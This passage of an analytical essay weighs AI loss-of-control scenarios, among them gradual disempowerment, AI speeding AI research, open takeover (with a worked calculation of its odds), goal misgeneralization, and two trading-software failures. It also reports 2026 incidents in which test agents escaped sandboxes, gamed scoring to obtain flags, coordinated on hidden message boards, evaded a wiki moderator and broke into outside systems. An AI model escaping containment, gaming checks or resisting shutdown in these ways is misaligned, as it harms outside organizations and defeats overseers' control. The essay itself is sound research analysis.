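People could also lose influence without any agent breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, as well as customers with wages to spend. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or boycotting a product. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose much of the leverage that comes from being needed, and their deliberate efforts to steer may also become less effective.

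Suppose a bank lets software approve small loans because it is faster than the staff. Its competitors do the same. The bank then lets the software handle larger loans, set interest rates and choose which branches to close. If a manager insists on reviewing every decision, the bank slows down and loses customers to its rivals. After twenty years, hardly anyone at the bank knows how to judge a loan.

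Every task in this story is familiar, and the bank adopted the software because it did those tasks well. Nobody planned the outcome, so no AI system had to work out how to bring it about. People did the adapting, with engineers retraining the software when the market changed and managers finding new uses for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no one agent causing a decisive event.

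AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works very well for goals that are easy to measure. For example, you can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages on voters like him and keeping the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make a good leader, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded.

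Christiano expects AI to make this difference much larger. A police force that judges itself by the number of complaints may at first reduce complaints by preventing crime. Later, its AI systems may search through huge numbers of strategies and find it easier to hide failures and discourage complaints. Officials will notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but Christiano thinks the whole system will eventually become too complicated for people to correct. Like Chollet's worry about algorithms that choose what people read, this scenario depends more on the number of attempts than on insight.

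A skeptic can still argue that AI systems without much fluid intelligence would leave people with some influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become better than people at almost every role in society. If AI systems handle routine loans but fail in a banking crisis, banks will keep people who can handle one, and those people will keep some influence. A comment on Christiano's essay, titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, also warns against imagining his systems as simple tools. So people could lose a lot of influence to systems that adapt poorly, but losing nearly all of it may require systems that adapt well.

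Critics of these scenarios can reply that people are able to take decisions back, sometimes quickly. In 2020 the British government canceled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set the final grades. The formula lowered nearly 40 percent of teachers' proposed grades. After four days of protests, the government dropped it and used the teachers' grades.

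But the government could do this because the teachers had already submitted their grades. The harm was also obvious on the first day, and the students' families could vote. The bank in the example would have a harder time because it would have to find and train hundreds of people to do work that its competitors do more cheaply with software.

Kulveit and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that people would take back decisions before it is too late. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People may also be getting richer, so they may not feel that anything is wrong. Christiano adds that a country that slows down could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

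*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled, or if early harms provoked strong laws, the loss of power could stop halfway. This objection is convincing for most institutions today, because they still employ people who know how to do the work. It will become less convincing wherever those people leave and nobody replaces them.

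This kind of handover counts as loss of control in the strict sense only once it is nearly irreversible. It would demand fluid intelligence mainly from people, who would have to recognize a situation no society has faced before and agree on what to do about it. Each AI system would only have to keep doing its job.

### AI systems that build better ones

Even if today's AI systems lack the fluid intelligence that loss of control requires, they might help build successors that have it. Agents write code, run experiments and analyze the results, which helps a company train a better model. That model speeds up work on the next one. The early systems only have to be useful to researchers. If a later system were dangerous, it could act as an insider, escape or try to take over.

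This process has begun, although people still direct it. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before October 2025.

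METR based its public estimate on an Anthropic index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the estimate depends on the method:

| Method | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast |
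| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times as fast |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this very uncertain. The acceleration may also be smaller on messy work whose results a computer can't easily score.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR saw that evidence, so its judgment deserves more weight than the public data alone. Still, accelerations of 1.4 and 2.8 times would have very different consequences.

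#### How much help the researchers must be getting

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, made a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power its developer uses for training, and on how efficiently the training uses it. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from better efficiency, and let *m* be how many times faster efficiency is improving now. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress doubles when

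(1 − *s*) + *s* × *m* = 2

which means that *m* = 1 + 1/*s*. If efficiency used to account for half of all progress, it now has to improve 3 times as fast. If it accounted for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

To improve efficiency, researchers need working time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally and that AI adds only to the working time. In that simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

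On these figures, a tenfold increase in research work only doubles the pace of progress. That fits Chollet's argument that bottlenecks slow self-improvement. But the bottlenecks have not stopped it, and METR found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said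 it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

#### Does research need fluid intelligence?

Research suits an agent that relies on persistence. A failed experiment uses time and computing power but doesn't set off an alarm, and the problem stays the same for the next attempt. Hardly anyone is trying to stop the agent, since the company wants it to succeed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, but METR's figures suggest that his own company was speeding up at the time.

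Some research still seems to require new ideas. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life", which suggested this could change soon.

Three AI researchers discussed the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a clear, measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. O'Neill's example was the origin of the GPT models. While DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill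 thought that choice came from human intuition and said nobody knows whether AI could make a similar leap.

If it can't, progress could stall. O'Neill described a trap in which AI needs a fundamentally new method to get any smarter, but existing AI isn't smart enough to find one. Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra thought AI would mainly struggle to keep setting goals, judging its results and choosing new goals for a long time without going off course. These are good reasons to think fully automated research would need fluid intelligence.

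But AI doesn't have to automate all of research to speed it up. If a human researcher has a promising idea, a thousand agents can test variations of it, doing routine work that used to take years. All three guests found it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might outperform the best human experts at all work done on a computer in three to four years, even though he thought poor judgment was still holding models back.

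In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel similarly says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. These views are consistent if researchers and today's models can build the missing abilities together.

On November 27, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed how soon this might happen in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks there is a better than even chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. He expects companies to fully automate AI research, probably in 2027. Soon afterward, he expects weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data to "melt away". The resulting systems would learn flexibly from all sorts of experience, which is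 much of what Chollet says is missing.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of such an explosion at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep multiplying the pace of research with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and he thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak to justify much confidence.

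Society has considerably more time under Erdil's forecast than under Kokotajlo's, but Erdil's forecast doesn't support the claim that AI will stay unable to adapt. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, which sells tens of thousands of very different games, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. Even on his slower forecast, a safety case based on a lack of fluid intelligence would probably be temporary.

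### Open takeover

In an open takeover, AI systems take power while people fight to keep it. The best-known recent account is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research. One of the resulting models, Agent-4, secretly pursues its own goals. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it races against a Chinese rival. Agent-4's successor wins the trust of officials, gains influence over the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 AI kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

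Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the speedup in AI research at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. That supports the early part of the scenario, in which research accelerates, but it isn't evidence for the ending, which also depends on the systems' goals and on how people respond.

An AI system attempting a takeover could use known methods for some steps, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and organizing supplies, and it could read many histories of wars and coups. But nobody has taken control from humanity as a whole, and human coups are an imperfect guide. A general who seizes a capital has human soldiers and can leave the power stations and farms to the people who already run them. An AI system would have to keep its data centers supplied with electricity and spare parts while people tried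 to cut off those supplies.

The AI system's opponents would also adapt. Governments could disconnect networks, destroy data centers and call up troops, and engineers would try things no manual describes. With the survival of their societies at stake, they would try another plan if one failed. The AI system might get only one chance, because a failed attempt would unite people against it.

The earlier formula for a step that an agent can retry, *q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), shows why adaptation matters so much here. Suppose a takeover includes ten moments when opponents do something unexpected, and a failed response ends the attempt half the time. An AI system that finds a good response on 20 percent of tries has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, chance of getting through each moment. It gets through all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. A system that finds a good response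 on 90 percent of tries gets through all ten in 58 percent of attempts. If there were only one such moment, the first system would get through it 33 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that persistence can't make up for poor adaptation for long when opponents keep creating new problems and a failure can end the attempt.

The skeptics' second premise, that loss of control requires fluid intelligence, is most convincing here. People who take the danger very seriously tend to assume much the same. By the time of the takeover in "AI 2027", the AI systems are far better than people at research. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who has superintelligence in mind, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that AI will be able to overthrow the government within a year unless companies slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With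 Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes him as seeing a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. If so, the system could win without first having experience of real wars or governments. But this argument is about systems that can apply what they have learned to very different situations, and a skeptic says present systems can't do that well enough.

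A less adaptable system might have a chance of taking control if people or other machines did some of the adapting for it. A political faction could use AI systems to seize power and then find that it had become dependent on them. Several AI systems could cooperate, with one planning and another negotiating, though systems with similar training would probably struggle with many of the same surprises.

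People could also make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more authority. In the ending of "AI 2027" where humanity dies, the AI avoids most resistance by making itself useful until it no longer needs people. Christiano's 2019 essay describes a future in which armies and police forces are so automated that a leader gives an order and nothing happens, and any attempt to respond depends on the same machines. AI systems in that world would need less ingenuity than systems that had to defeat an independent human army, because people would already have handed over the means of resisting.

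### A ranking by novelty

The following table ranks these four scenarios and the self-sustaining agent from least to most novelty for the AI systems involved, after counting the help that people are likely to give them. The ranking is a judgment, because nobody has a common scale for novelty across such different situations. A low rank doesn't mean that a scenario is likely.

| Scenario | Novelty demanded | Reason for the rank | Confidence in the rank |
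|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradual loss of influence | Low for each system | AI systems do familiar jobs, and people and institutions do most of the adapting | Fairly high for a partial loss; low for a complete one, which may require AI that can replace people in unfamiliar situations |
| 2. Trusted insider | Low for serious harm, moderate for a lasting loss of control | The agent already has access, but it has to deal with people who may notice what it is doing | Moderate, because so much depends on the organization |
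| 3. Self-sustaining agent | Moderate | Copying is routine, but markets change and defenders respond; neglected machines would make survival easier | Moderate; worms have lasted for years, but no AI agent is known to have done so |
| 4. AI research that produces more adaptable successors | Moderate with human researchers, high without them | Agents can do much of the routine work, but someone may still have to find fundamentally new ideas | Low, because experts disagree about how much of research requires such ideas |
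| 5. Open takeover | Very high | The situation has no precedent, opponents keep changing their methods, and failure may be final | High for last place; low for exactly how much fluid intelligence it would take |

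## Can poor adaptation itself cause loss of control?

Poor adaptation can itself make a powerful AI system hard to control. When conditions change, the system may keep doing what it did before, quickly and competently, even though nobody wants that any more. A skeptic who treats poor adaptation as a safeguard has to weigh this danger against whatever protection it gives.

An AI system can stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal there, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example, a delivery robot that has never encountered snow might cross it without trouble but leave the parcel at an address where the customer no longer lives. If the robot got stuck in the snow instead, that would be a failure of skill.

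### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The game generates new layouts automatically, but during training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent played well, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

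The success rate alone can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept running past it.

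Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned instead. One part of the agent chose its moves, and another estimated how promising each situation was. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Neither part had learned to value the coin, and the two had learned different things. Someone looking only at the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

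Their other experiments used mazes:

| Training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with too few keys | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

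The agent with the keys is the most relevant to worries about AI seeking power. Collecting every key was a good policy while keys were scarce, but the agent kept doing it when half of them were useless. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to gather resources because they would work out that resources help, but this agent did it out of habit, which takes much less intelligence.

To separate goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is that an agent pursuing some goal produced it, and the other is that a mechanism without any goal did. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and

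*p*(path | agent with a goal) > *p*(path | mechanism without one)

In a small grid world, researchers calculated a 99.99 percent probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it took a path to the target's old location. The probability was about 7 percent for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody can run it on a commercial agent.

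### Is this really a failure to adapt?

A skeptic could object that the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal because its training was ambiguous, not because it lacked intelligence. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward, so nothing in its training showed which one the researchers wanted. A much more intelligent agent would have had the same evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that when a training environment is ambiguous between goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one while staying capable elsewhere.

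This objection is right about the cause, so more fluid intelligence would not necessarily fix the problem. In the experiments, training that separated the two goals helped. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. The maze agent was harder to correct, and kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

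To use this remedy, developers have to guess which coincidence in their training data will mislead the system. The CoinRun training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

Suppose a company trains an agent to keep websites online, and every outage in its training is an accident. One day the staff take a site down on purpose because hackers are using it to steal data. The agent restarts the site. When the staff shut down the server, the agent moves the site to a backup, as it learned to do when hardware fails. It is undermining human control without any wish to survive, any plan to deceive or any new idea. The staff can still cut off its access, so this is not yet a loss of control in the strict sense, but it shows how an agent could resist people *because* it fails to notice that the situation has changed.

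Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use everything it knows to bring about a bad outcome.

### Evidence from language models

Companies train language models in several stages, often with different aims, so it matters whether a later stage replaces the goals from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 small maze agents. Each learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, and most were then trained on a different target. The agents were tested on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of them new combinations. Their choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of the objects predicted the favorite in about 90 percent of the pairs not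 used to fit it. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If large language models behave similarly, a final round of safety training could leave older goals partly in place, but the maze results alone can't show that they do.

In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues produced a generalization failure in a small language model, described in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught the model two ways of behaving, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model behaved like Alice about half the time and like Bob the rest. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled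 B fell from 40 percent to zero.

The model still had the knowledge, since it could answer under the other label. In one variation, instead of refusing, it gave the letter after the correct one, which requires working out the correct answer first. Another version used years as labels. After training on tasks marked 2025, the model underperformed on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't fix its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who retrained such a model every year would see good results on that year's tasks, but the model would underperform again on the next year's.

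Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately caused these failures, mostly in a one-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions. Their experiments show that training can improve a model's results while making its behavior elsewhere much worse. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training or in agents doing real work.

Longer tasks add to the problem for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such systems fail, warns that even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Developers can reward a model for each correct step instead of only for the final answer. However, the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, and an agent could still pursue the wrong goal through steps that are each sensible.

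### Knight Capital, August 2012

Software much simpler than AI has already acted too fast for its operators to control. Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the firm's failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

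Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function needed a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and never retested the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the switch for the old function, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers.

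On August 1, orders that reached the eighth server turned the old function back on. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The fault cost Knight over $460 million.

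The staff had a chance to prevent it, because Knight's system sent them 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they didn't normally read such messages. The firm also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight eventually stopped the trading, though the SEC's order doesn't explain exactly how.

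Human adaptability protects people from a badly adapting machine only if they have enough time to use it. Knight's engineers had plenty of fluid intelligence, which the router lacked entirely, but they had never seen the problem before, the software was making 1,500 trades a second while they worked on it, and the first fix they tried made things worse.

### The flash crash, May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US stock prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

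At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had used human traders as well as programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

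The program's rule works well if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. That afternoon, it meant instead that fast automated trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The rising volume made the program sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows how this can get out of hand. Let *m* be the number of contracts that change hands because the program sells one, including that sale. In the next minute, the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in response. If each buyer keeps the contract, *m* is 1 and the effect soon dies out. If buyers resell it so often that *m* exceeds about 11, then

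0.09 × *m* > 1

and the program's own sales cause it to sell more and more. The rule hasn't changed, but it has become dangerous because the market around it has.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the fast trading firms did not cause the crash but made prices more volatile. The version later published in the *Journal of Finance* found that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

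The futures fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price then rose more than 40 points, or almost 4 percent, in three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

In the market for individual stocks, many firms' trading systems also paused automatically so that people could check what was happening. So many firms withdrew at once that some stocks had almost no buyers or sellers left, and a few trades went through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, after people had checked their systems and resumed trading. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

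Individual investors still lost money. Many had placed standing orders to sell if a price fell too far, and the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. In a speech that September, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, calculated that those investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10 percent below the day's closing price.

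### Why these failures were short

Both failures ended within an hour, one because Knight stopped its orders and the other after an automatic pause gave traders time to react. None of the software copied itself, hid or acted to keep itself running. These serious accidents disprove the claim that machines without fluid intelligence can't do great harm on their own. But they were not loss of control in the strict sense, because regaining control took little effort. Knight's $460 million loss came from 45 minutes of bad trades, not from stopping them. Computer worms have lasted far longer, but they ran on other people's neglected machines.

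The pauses in the stock market suggest that AI systems might be harder to stop once people depend on them. A five-second halt calmed the futures market, but when many firms' systems paused at the same time, some stocks lost nearly all their buyers because the market had come to depend on those systems. Switching off a badly adapting system that ran hospitals or a power grid could also do harm, so people might put up with its mistakes for a long time even though they were able to stop it. Poor adaptation would then contribute to a passive loss of control.

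### Would better adaptation make AI safer?

A more adaptable router might have detected that it was buying shares no customer had ordered. An adaptable website agent could infer that the staff had taken the site down on purpose, or ask them if the reason was unclear.

But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. If a more adaptable CoinRun agent had still learned to run to the end of the level, it would get there even in levels that stopped the original. Bengio and colleagues warn that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively and deceive the people overseeing them. They describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

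The same upgrade can make accidents less likely and a lasting escape more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts a system's yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of systems have a goal that conflicts with human control, and that the upgrade raises such a system's chance of a lasting escape from 0.1 percent to 20 percent. The overall chance of a lasting escape is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.005 percent, before the upgrade and 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, after it. Developers would see far fewer accidents and could reasonably think their systems had become safer, even though a lasting escape had become 200 times as likely. If they could reduce the share of systems with such goals from 5 percent to 0.025 percent or less, the upgrade would lower the accident rate without making a lasting escape more likely.

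## What did the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those organizations. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May had already documented 44 cases at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The later incidents drew far more attention because they affected outsiders.

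### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

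Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by three investigators whom METR and Redwood Research sent to OpenAI. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and those stuck on impossible exercises began looking there for ways to cheat.

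Agents had been misusing the store for two months by then. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
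| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overload the store and it fails; OpenAI blocks their known routes |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet through a different flaw and build a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed login details for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
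| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; a new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |

Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time. Although these agents shared blind spots, they benefited more from their numbers because each could start from what the others had found.

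The agents gained nothing from all this effort. They had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the program did not include it.

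Some of the agents' methods were routine for human intruders, such as looking for login details that people had carelessly left online. But they also found several flaws that the software's makers had not known about, both in OpenAI's store and at Hugging Face. The best evidence that the agents adapted is their recovery in July. OpenAI had closed their way out and wiped their message board, but within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents had found another way out and another way to leave messages.

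OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned that the store was a good place to look. If so, the recovery shows less intelligence by Chollet's definition. But the model could not have learned about the new flaw in training, so the agents still had to find it themselves.

Persistence mattered at least as much. The agents could fail repeatedly inside the sandbox without anyone stopping them, so *d*, the chance that a failed try ends the attempt, was close to zero. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved; agents with easier exercises had less reason to look for help.

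The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained login details and some internal data. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, says the campaign lasted about four and a half days and adds that the company found no unauthorized change in any software it released. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. By then the attack had slowed, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20 and later cut off its researchers' access to the main model.

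This incident supports the threat-modelers' view that agents can cause serious harm, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents cannot adapt. It favors the skeptics on lasting escape, because the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and the company could end the attack by stopping its own tests.

### A message board on a German wiki

While some agents left notes in OpenAI's software store, others used a public website. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI had given timed tasks of finding information online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but in May they discovered that they could edit DSEWiki, a small German site for programmers, and began using it to trade answers.

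*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. The agents discussed how to escape their sandbox, attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Fortune (2026), and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, which made the agents easier to detect.

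Editing a wiki requires no special skill, since these sites invite anyone to edit them. The agents showed more ingenuity when a moderator began deleting their pages in June. One posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, and SecurityWeek reports that agents changed the style of their posts to avoid deletion. These adaptations were simple, but the agents made them in response to a person who was trying to stop them.

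The moderator failed to stop the agents. Their activity ended abruptly after the site had visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that the company stopped it. The harm was modest. OpenAI called the episode a misalignment incident but, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records, disputed that it was hacking. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) found that agents had used more than ten other sites for unauthorized communication, and said that this was not hacking either.

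The skeptics can fairly cite the wiki incident as another case in which agents were easy to stop, but only the company running them could stop them easily. If an agent had copied itself to outside computers, there would be no such company running it, and everyone trying to stop it would be in a position more like the moderator's.

### Claude and the unsealed test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found that three models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Each model had been doing a security exercise to find hidden data on simulated computers.

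The models faced few barriers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the test environment connected. According to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise and got in using basic, well-known methods.

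SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that six runs were involved, four of which affected the same organization. That is about one in every 23,500 runs reviewed. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover it until the July review.

These cases fit the threat-modelers' argument well, since ordinary skills were enough to break into real organizations. They are also examples of poor adaptation causing harm. The models had learned to attack whatever computers an exercise contained, and they kept attacking competently after the exercise had, in effect, ended. A model that had questioned what it was told about the internet might have stopped. The cases provide little evidence about lasting escape, because the models were attempting an exercise and had no reason to continue once they had finished it.

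### Break-ins during ordinary work

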